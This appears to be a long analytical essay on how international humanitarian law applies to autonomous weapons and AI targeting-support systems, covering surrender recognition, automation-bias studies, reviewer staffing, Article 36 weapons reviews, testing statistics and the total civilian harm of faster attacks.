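A gun that defends a warship against missiles is the easiest case for the existing law. The ICRC classes an enemy missile as a military objective "by nature", meaning that its military character does not depend on how it is used. A tank or a military radar is too. A missile will not become civilian between the gun's activation and the shot, it has nobody on board, and it cannot surrender. Few civilian objects fly low and straight at a warship as fast as a missile does, so a narrow target profile filters out most civilian traffic even if the gun stays on for hours.

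The duty to take precautions is also easier to satisfy. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, which lawyers usually treat as slightly less demanding than "everything feasible". A person cannot feasibly approve each shot, and without the gun the ship might sink with its crew. But in a busy strait or near an airport, the crew may have to leave automatic mode off or limit the directions in which the gun can fire. A system designed to hit missiles can misclassify an aircraft, as the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 showed.

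Unlike missiles, some objects have a legal status that depends on how people use them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus looks the same throughout, and a commander activating the weapon cannot know who will be on board when the weapon finds it. For the same reason, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to use a weapon against troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger it.

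### Weapons that target people

The hardest case is a weapon that targets people, because their legal status can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them for personal gain remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy becomes a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts, even though the two could look identical on camera.

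Surrender is just as difficult to recognise, since no treaty lists the gestures that count. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

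Article 41 protects only people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise "in the circumstances", as out of the fight. An artillery crew 20 kilometres away often cannot know that someone it is firing at is trying to surrender, and a defender of weapons that choose their own targets can point to this comparison. But an armed drone may be ten metres from a soldier whose raised hands are clearly visible in its video. If a person watching that video would have held fire, it is hard to argue that nobody should have recognised the surrender. The outcome under Article 41 depends on whether the law judges the attacker by what the drone's software could recognise or by what the force could have recognised with a person watching. The ICRC's view of precautions points to the second standard whenever it was feasible to have somebody watch.

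Engineers could program the drone to spare anyone who raises their hands or lies still. Some enemy soldiers would soon learn to do this until the drone had passed and then start shooting again, even though the Protocol forbids soldiers to attack after pretending to surrender. Commanders would then press for stricter settings that spared fewer people. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they can shout an order, take cover and see what the other person does.

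A short time limit would also help less with wounded soldiers than with civilian traffic, because the attack itself produces the wounded, while civilians enter the area from outside at a rate the commander can try to estimate. If ten drones dive at a group of ten soldiers, the first explosions may leave several of them unconscious or unable to fight before the remaining drones arrive. The ICRC warns that large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may leave no survivors. Depending on how a force uses such weapons, it could violate the separate ban on fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

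The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that existing law bans all such weapons. It wants a treaty to ban them outright, and in August it described its proposed prohibitions as additional to existing IHL. Until states agree to such a ban, commanders and their lawyers have to judge each use of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon separately, before they know whom it will target.

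## Is a human's quick approval of an AI recommendation enough?

A decision-support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, shows an officer each proposed target before anyone attacks it. But the officer may look for only a few seconds, as Lavender's users reportedly did. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, though it has no rule about approving a machine's proposals. Approval alone doesn't meet that requirement, because an officer can click "approve" without verifying anything.

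### What the duty to verify covers

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, splits AI-supported targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. Lawyers and commanders first decide which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, such as the members of an armed group. They then choose how to find these targets and which signs to recognise them by. Software and its users apply those signs to particular people. Finally, someone has to locate each person and confirm their identity. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was a failure of identification, because the planners had mistaken the embassy for another building.

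The choice of signs matters most when fighters wear no uniform. Software can then combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address, into a score. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. If there are 10,000 fighters, the system finds 5,000 of them and wrongly marks about 50 civilians. A commander who wants to find more fighters has to lower the required score, which also marks more civilians. Whoever sets the required score therefore affects how many mistakes the approving officer has to catch.

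The officer can catch the software's mistakes in two ways. One, which Wolf calls a "human plausibility test", is to look at the proposal and some of the data behind it and ask whether it looks right. The other is to check something the software did not take into account. Lavender's users reportedly did this when they checked that the target was a man. That check would expose a mistake if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian.

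How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible. In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals and 20% of them are wrong. A precaution that halves the error rate removes 100 mistakes. If only 1% are wrong, the same precaution removes five, and a commander could more easily justify leaving it out. A force has to know the system's error rate to make this comparison, and Wolf lists measuring it as the first possible precaution when choosing the signs.

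### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and check it too little. An officer might approve an attack on a school that the software has listed as a barracks, or overlook a school next to a real barracks because no warning appeared on the screen. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the *Vincennes*. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

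Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

To measure the bias in future officers, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then usually gave the cadet a second opinion, which they said came from an AI or a human analyst, and the cadet could change the answer. The second opinion was right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 for a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

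In the easier rounds, a careful look was enough to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals are 4–12% and 15–21%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

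Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates how common aversion was. They base the cadets' figure on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

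Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test training. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% correct and the public got 52%, when guessing would have given about 50%. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but the cadets may also have differed in other ways, because West Point selects its students and those who took part were volunteers. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the machine's answer first.

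The Houston Herald describes an earlier experiment that found much more deference. When an AI disagreed with people's target identifications, they reversed about 58% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because West Point's 8% is a share of all cases of wrong advice, including those where the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli law lecturer, and two colleagues built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause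 a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

The result is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and an officer could trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many of its mistakes. It is also unclear whether the extra detail improved the participants' judgement or just made the software more persuasive.

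The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battles in which software labelled what was on the screen and participants chose whether to shoot. The Centre concluded that people may not always give information from such software any weight.

The experiments reveal little about how an officer judges a proposal after reviewing many others the same night. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the reported checks of under a minute probably had several causes: automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Commanders can reduce the pressure and fatigue by changing quotas and shifts. Kahn and colleagues doubt that officers had only seconds to decide, and think the errors reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.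 If they are right, better training for reviewers would not have prevented the errors.

### Before the approver sees the target

The final approval comes late in a long process. American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, and NATO's is similar. The commander sets objectives, and staff then find and rank targets and compare the weapons that could hit them. The commander assigns forces, which carry out the attack, and analysts assess the results, which can lead to new targets. AI can help find and rank targets, suggest weapons, estimate civilian harm and update the plan during the attack.

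Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such software is less harmless than the word "support" implies. In their case study, Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza since October 2023, they find that the software helped identify, select and nominate targets. By the time a person approves a strike, the software may have influenced which targets are on the list, which come first and how dangerous each one seems. Dorsey and Bo worry most about the combination of speed, system errors and human bias, which they think can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

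Commanders have always depended on other people's selections, though, because none could examine all the raw intelligence. AI changes how easily a commander can question the selection. A human analyst can usually explain why a building is on the list and how old the photograph is. Software can supply the same information only if its designers built it to record that information and gave the user a way to find it.

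Rules for autonomous weapons often do not cover cases where a person quickly approves an AI recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to software that recommends targets. They attribute this to the mistaken presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

### How many reviewers do a thousand targets need?

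Even a rapid rate of targeting can leave time for verification, because reviewers can work in parallel. On the first day of the war on Iran, the American rate was a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers needed at any moment is the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. At about 42 targets an hour, if each review takes half an hour, 21 people working round the clock are enough, or 63 people a day in eight-hour shifts.

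Opinio Juris cites reports that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, giving each target the same half-hour review would require 500 people working at once.

| Time per review | Reviewers at work for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers at work for 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 84 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 500 |
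| 2 hours | 84 | 2,000 |

These figures assume that targets arrive evenly. If half of the day's 1,000 targets arrived in the first four hours and none could wait, 63 reviewers would have to work at the same time. A second independent reviewer for each target would double the numbers.

Even so, a large military could staff this review at the lower rate. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Adding 63 reviewers would bring the total to 83, still 96% fewer than in 2003, though the comparison is rough. Lawyers and analysts who know the area are hard to find at short notice, but an army that plans to strike 1,000 targets in a day can plan to train reviewers in advance.

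A half-hour review delays each strike by half an hour, but with enough reviewers the force can still hit as many targets per day. The delay usually matters little if the target is a building, but if it is a mobile missile launcher, there may only be time for a much shorter check.

A force therefore cannot excuse a 20-second review of a fixed target just by pointing to how fast its software works, because the force decided how many reviewers to employ and how many targets to attack. The ICRC reasons similarly about autonomous weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns organisations not to let false ideas about what AI can do lead them into hasty or under-resourced decisions. Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey, writing for Opinio Juris, fear that if very fast approval becomes normal, lawyers may start to judge what is "feasible" or "reasonable" by that practice, which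 would weaken the legal standard.

### Targets vetted in advance

A quick approval can be enough if other people have already verified the target properly. The last reviewer then only needs to check whether anything relevant has changed, such as who is using a targeted building. Former American officials describe the fixed targets in Iran this way.

This defence depends on how recent the earlier work was. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary featuring a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. He said that internal rules required analysts to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but that records went for years without review. By his account, analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and senior staff knew and accepted this. The allegation comes from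 one man, though it fits other reports about the Minab school. The building had been a school for more than ten years, so if it was a fully developed target, analysts should have rechecked it at least twice in that time.

Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and that Grok, a language model made by the American company xAI, had generated 2,000 of them. If so, it matters a great deal whether Grok picked out and ranked targets from a vetted list or proposed new ones. Forces can rely on the earlier work behind a vetted list if it is up to date, but someone has to do all the verification of a new target before the strike.

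### What a reviewer must be able to see, question and refuse

The Protocol does not specify what information or powers a reviewer needs. But nobody can verify a target without seeing the evidence for it, and a score or label is not evidence. The reviewer also needs to know what data the software used and how old it is. Even twenty-one reviewers with half an hour each would have approved the Minab school as a target if they had seen only its database entry. A recent satellite image could have shown them the school's separate entrance.

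More reviewers help only if their information differs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors, missing 20. An equally good second reviewer who works independently would miss four of those. But if all 20 come from one outdated record that the second reviewer also consults, all 20 are likely to remain.

Reviewers also have to be able to act on a doubt. They may need to call an analyst, ask for another drone flight or wait for an answer, and in the meantime the target must not be approved by default. Officers have a strong reason to approve if they must explain every rejection but no approvals, or if their superiors count the targets approved per shift.

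A force can test whether its review works by counting how many proposals its reviewers reject. If 10% of proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches only half of the errors, the chance that the reviewer rejects none of 100 proposals is 0.6%. A run of 100 approvals would therefore be strong evidence that the review is not working, unless far fewer than 10% of the proposals are wrong. The force could also measure directly how many errors reviewers catch by planting false targets among the real ones, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from attacking them. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

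Reviewers could also record their own view of the evidence before they see the software's conclusion, as the West Point cadets did. This might reduce automation bias, although that experiment did not compare it with showing the software's conclusion first. It would take more time per target, but judging by the staffing figures, a large military could often spare the time.

### When software improves verification

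People also make targeting errors without AI. The *Vincennes* crew was under time pressure, but the planners who chose the Chinese embassy had much longer to decide. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a system with AI should wrongly mark more civilians as targets than one that relies on people alone. If it marks fewer, the duty to verify may favour using it.

When enemy artillery fires, for example, radar can trace the shell back to the gun, and the defenders have to fire back before the gun moves. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) quotes Megan Ezekannagha, a national security law fellow, who argues that AI can speed up this process within existing law and "strengthen compliance by improving target validation". Her argument is persuasive for this use because the radar track is only seconds old. The track cannot show whether families live next to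 the gun, but software can check the position against a map of homes and schools faster than an officer could.

Still, Woodcock and Dorsey point out that people and AI systems produce results together, so an unaided person's error rate should be compared with that of the whole process, not just the software's. In the CNN account of Minab, the software warned its users that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead anyway. A force could instead set the software to block any strike based on an out-of-date record until a named officer has entered new evidence. That would slow only the attacks whose evidence most needs checking.

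## Can testing and legal review before use replace judgement during an attack?

A setting that blocks strikes based on out-of-date records can't be relied on until someone has checked that it works. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This review takes place long before any attack, and the duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. Reviewers can reject a weapon, approve it, or approve it with conditions that go into the operating procedures.

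### Who reviews new weapons

As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises the practice but has not called it a customary duty. The ICRC thinks every state must review its weapons anyway, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36, requiring a review only before a weapon enters service and only for compliance with IHL. Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all international law that binds the state.

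Many of the states that have accepted Article 36 seem to ignore it. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. Others may conduct them in secret.

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support (Lieber Institute, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, 2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons without an outside check and usually keeps the result secret. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also point to the lack of standard methods. As a result, outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was careful.

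### What autonomy adds to the review

The reviewer of a new rifle mainly has to ask whether soldiers can aim it and whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering, because the soldier will decide whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision itself, so the reviewer must also ask how well it can tell a tank from a bus in different weather and what it does when its sensor data is unclear. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) concludes that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover targeting law as well as the traditional rules on weapons.

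Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that tells combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A legal reviewer can approve it with a checklist, so that commanders use it only in conditions where it works. This helps commanders, who cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will meet, because the reviewer has had months to find out where it fails.

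But a reviewer cannot make the whole judgement in advance. Buchan describes a soldier who fires into a wood after hearing a rustle. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, unless she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood. The rifle is the same in both cases, so reviewing it cannot show whether the attack is indiscriminate. Tests can show how often a drone recognises a tank, but not whether destroying a particular tank will be worth the expected harm to the families living beside it. Somebody still has to assess that for each attack. The ICRC calls reviews essential but not sufficient.

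### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even the technical part of a review is demanding, because rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose that engineers test a weapon *n* times and count a failure whenever it would have attacked something unlawfully, such as a civilian car. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

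(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, at that rate |
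|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials alone cannot show that. Even a rate of 0.1% would matter in a large war. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and over that many engagements, a 0.1% rate would produce about 13 failures on average.

Testing is much better at exposing a bad weapon than at showing that a good one is reliable. Trumbull's hypothetical drone, which mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, would have a 96% chance of making that mistake at least once in 30 test encounters with school buses. An army that skips testing because it cannot afford 3,000 trials also gives up the first few dozen, which are the cheapest and most useful part.

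Engineers can run trials by flying a drone without a warhead over a training area and recording what it would have attacked, and they can run many more in simulation. But only independent trials count in the formula. If 30 flights produce 100 images each, and the software gets the images from each flight either all right or all wrong, the engineers have 30 independent trials, not 3,000.

Engineers need fewer trials if they understand why a system works. They can largely calculate how a ship's gun will respond to an object's speed and course. But they often cannot explain why a neural network labelled one vehicle a tank and another a bus. Buchan warns that without such an explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

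If 1,000 drones run the same program, they all share its flaws. Soldiers differ, so one soldier's blind spot is usually not shared by the whole army. This is a reason to put an autonomous weapon through 3,000 trials before use, even though no army does that with a soldier.

### When the trials stop being representative

The calculation also assumes that the weapon will meet the same conditions in war as in testing, but an enemy has good reason to change them. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because opponents hack them, feed them false signals and use decoys, and because the weapons can interact unpredictably with other weapons. Buchan mentions that a school bus could be altered so that software mistakes it for a military transport.

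Suppose a weapon fails in 0.05% of engagements under test conditions, but in 5% when the enemy uses a trick the testers did not foresee. If the enemy uses it in one engagement out of ten, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.55%, which is about 11 times the rate in testing. More trials without the trick would not have revealed the problem. An enemy that finds a rare failure it can exploit may cause it more often.

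A new setting can have the same effect without any enemy effort. Software trained on summer images may perform worse in snow, and a weapon tested in open country will meet different vehicles in a city. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three kinds of civilian vehicle make 60 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% separately in each would take 180,000 trials without a failure. Engineers can reduce the number if they have good evidence that some combinations are alike, or the reviewer can limit approval to the conditions tested.

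The weapon itself also changes. According to the Lieber Institute's article, developers improve AI systems continuously, so buying one can be more like buying a service than buying goods. A single legal review at purchase will therefore soon be out of date.

Lawyers disagree about when to repeat a weapon's legal review. Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 only after a material change. Software that defends a force's own network would need another review if the force modified it to attack an intruder's network as well, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. The ICRC says a new review is required whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, including changes the software makes by learning. The chair of the CCW expert group found the word "substantially"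 ambiguous and replaced it with "material" in the group's draft in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

"Material" is hardly clearer when applied to a neural network. Retraining one on a few thousand new images may take an afternoon and alter how it classifies vehicles that were not in those images. Nobody can know whether the change is material without testing the new version. A sensible compromise would be to run automated tests after every update and repeat the legal review if the results shift or the system gains a new function. Weekly updates that each needed 3,000 trials would require 156,000 trials a year, which is realistic only in simulation. The testers would also have to keep some trials secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the software until it passed those tests.

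### Must states review software that proposes targets?

Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" but defines neither term. Buchan adopts a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Under this definition, states must review Lavender and the Gospel because these systems help officers find targets, even though a human makes the final decision, but need not review software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

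The American policy is narrower, since it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. Software can count as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor built into a missile system. Buchan considers all of Iron Dome one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to firing at it. A program like Maven, which passes its proposals to an officer, could fall outside the American requirement. According to a 2022 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, debates about autonomous weapons often overlook decision aids, which have no suitable forum of their own.

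The narrow reading has a practical advantage, because armed forces use an enormous amount of software and a few lawyers cannot review all of it. But it makes the duty to review depend on whether someone has to click "approve", even if that person looks at each target for 20 seconds. The Lieber Institute's article proposes a better approach, which is to ask what the software does and whether international law regulates that function. Lawyers would then review a program that ranks targets or estimates civilian deaths, whatever its label, but not one that orders spare parts.

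Such a review could be useful even where the software makes no errors. Buchan considers Where's Daddy?, the program that reportedly told Israeli officers when a targeted man had come home. It could track every man correctly and still lead officers to attack houses full of relatives. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders of this risk and require them, before each strike, to estimate civilian harm carefully and consider waiting or using a smaller weapon.

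The reviewer should also test the software together with the people who will use it, under a realistic workload. Rested officers who see ten proposals a day would probably catch more mistakes than officers in the middle of a war.

### Better reviews, secrecy and cost

Most proposals for better reviews call for more realistic tests. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), says states "should" simulate how autonomous weapons would be used in operations, and the ICRC wants tests in varied environments. A simulation is realistic only if the
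simulated enemy is, so a force could pay a separate team to try to fool the weapon and reward the team for every failure it finds.

States have not agreed on how reliable a weapon must be to pass legal review. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) observed that a test may show a weapon recognising lawful targets 30, 80 or 100% of the time, and thought that reviewers could decide what was acceptable only case by case. The legal standard of care is probably what is reasonable, which does not set a number either. A single threshold would be poorly suited to both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts vehicles. But states could agree that every review must give an upper bound on the failure rate, list the conditions in which it holds, and estimate how many times the armed forces expect to use the weapon. A minister who approved a 1% bound for 10,000 uses would have to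 accept in writing that about 100 failures were possible.

States and companies have serious reasons to keep such figures secret. A published list of conditions in which a weapon fails would show an enemy how to make it fail, and companies want to protect their software. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. But these reasons do not justify hiding how weapons are tested and reviewed. Australia published its guide to legal reviews in 2024, and France has suggested that states exchange their procedures and define best practices together. A state could disclose how many trials it requires and who can veto a weapon without revealing what causes sensor errors.

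Sometimes even the state's own reviewers cannot get the test results, because the company that built the weapon may hold them and its contract may not require it to share them. A government has the most leverage to demand them before it pays, which supports SIPRI's (2026) view that states put their legal obligations into practice through procurement. But governments are speeding up procurement to get AI into service sooner, according to a UNODA summary of SIPRI's work, and this leaves less time for testing.

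Whether field trials are affordable depends heavily on the weapon. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, 3,000 trials would cost $30 million, which might be a small part of the price of a missile-defence system but more than a small country spends on drones. States that buy the same weapon could share the trials and their cost. Each would still have to conduct its own legal review, because Article 36 does not let a buyer rely on the seller's conclusion or another government's, and because one state may have tested the weapon for use in a desert while another plans to use it in cities.

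## Does the law limit the total harm of faster attacks?

A weapon can pass its legal review, hit only lawful targets and still kill civilians, because IHL permits expected civilian harm that is not excessive. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that AI can speed up and multiply attacks until meaningful precautions become difficult or impossible. Even if officers take every precaution, faster targeting can increase the number of lawful attacks and therefore the number of civilian deaths.

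### One attack at a time

IHL sets no limit on the total civilian harm from lawful attacks. Proportionality in attack compares the harm from each attack with the military advantage of that attack, so the thousandth attack can be as lawful as the first. Suppose that every attack in a campaign is lawful and has an expected toll of 0.5 civilian deaths. Increasing the pace from 50 attacks a day to 1,000 would then raise the expected toll from 25 deaths a day to 500.

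Total harm becomes more predictable as the number of attacks grows. Suppose each attack kills 0.5 civilians on average, and the deaths follow a Poisson distribution. An officer who approves one attack has a 61% chance of killing no civilians, while a general who orders 1,000 can be 95% sure that between about 456 and 544 civilians will die. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, but no article requires the general to weigh that total against the aims of the war.

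Under IHL, several strikes with a common, limited purpose can count as one attack, so their harm can be assessed together. In *Strategic Proportionality*, Lubell and Cohen (2020) stress that this never extends to the war as a whole. After the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel maintained that if it could justify the civilian deaths in each operation, IHL did not require it to assess the total. Lubell and Cohen accept that this may be a correct reading of IHL but find the result troubling.

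The rule restrains the total indirectly. Destroying a tenth radar may bring little advantage once the other nine are gone, so as a force works through its list, it should find more attacks whose expected harm is excessive. But this works only if someone reassesses the remaining targets as the war changes, which is harder when a force approves hundreds at once. Suppose four bridges lead to a town's only hospital and all four are lawful targets. If the strikes are days apart, the officer considering the last bridge knows that destroying it will cut off the hospital. But when four officers each approve a strike in the same hour, each may assume the other three bridges will stand.

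Some harm is also hard to attribute to any single attack. Lubell and Cohen point out that mental harm often results from long exposure to war rather than from one event. They also mention the cholera outbreak in Yemen, which researchers blamed on the Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes and blockades.

### Restraint that the law did not require

IHL forbids many attacks but never requires armed forces to carry one out. Commanders have often not attacked lawful targets, either by choice or because they could not find them. In *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War* (International Law Studies, 2026), Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that IHL rests on an unstated assumption that armed forces will use less force than it permits. They think decision-support systems could seriously weaken the moral scruples, practical considerations and technological limits that have held forces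 back.

In a separate essay, Shereshevsky argues that when software finds lawful targets far faster than analysts can, as Kochavi said Israel's did in 2021, a force can carry out more of the attacks that the law permits. Shereshevsky worries most about wars in which the two sides are so hostile that moral and practical restraint is already weak.

How much the total harm rises depends on what was limiting the number of attacks. A force cannot attack more targets than it can find and vet, or more than it has weapons and crews to hit. If it can vet 50 targets a day and has weapons for 300, it can carry out 50 attacks. Software that raises the number of vetted targets to 1,000 would allow 300 attacks, and the expected deaths would rise from 25 to 150 a day. Cheap drones could then increase the number of attacks it has weapons for. But if the force had weapons for only 50 attacks, the software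 would change which targets it hit without increasing their number. It might save lives by letting commanders choose targets with fewer civilians nearby.

Legal interpretation can also lengthen the list of targets. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* uses "warification" to describe how warring parties press for broader readings of the law, so that more people, places and technologies become permissible targets.

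Shereshevsky presents the loss of restraint as a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding, and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without decision-support systems. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 without such software. But a shortage of identified targets restrains forces that insist on a specific lawful target for each attack, not forces willing to burn down a city. AI may therefore increase attacks most among forces that try to obey the law.

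According to *The Paradox of Power* (2019), wars fought by liberal democracies have become much less devastating than past wars, even though weapons have become more powerful. The article attributes this partly to advanced militaries restraining themselves against weaker enemies. This is a serious objection to treating technology as the main restraint. However, the article appeared before the reported uses of AI in Gaza and Iran, and self-restraint can weaken under a different government or after a terrible attack.

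Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including limits on military AI, restraint built into the software and changes to both bodies of law. One is a stricter rule of proportionality in attack for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only in strikes on high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by placing more soldiers among civilians.

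A threshold for each strike would also do little to limit total harm. A threshold of five expected deaths would allow all 1,000 attacks in the example above, because each has an expected toll of 0.5. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would work better because it would reduce the number of attacks. But both rules would apply only to strikes that use the software, so a force might avoid them by going back to less accurate methods.

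### The whole operation

Proportionality in self-defence, unlike the IHL rule, concerns the response as a whole. The International Court of Justice (2003) applied it this way in *Oil Platforms*, a case about American attacks on Iranian oil installations. In April 1988 American forces attacked two platforms as part of Operation Praying Mantis, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court refused to assess the platform attacks in isolation, saying it could not "close its eyes to the scale of the whole operation", which it found disproportionate. An earlier attack, in October 1987, was not part of such an operation, and the Court thought it might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran.

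The passage is useful but limited as a precedent. The Court had already found no proof of an armed attack by Iran, so it could have rejected the American claim of self-defence without this passage. Operation Praying Mantis also lasted only one day, so the judgment offers little guidance on assessing a campaign that lasts for weeks.

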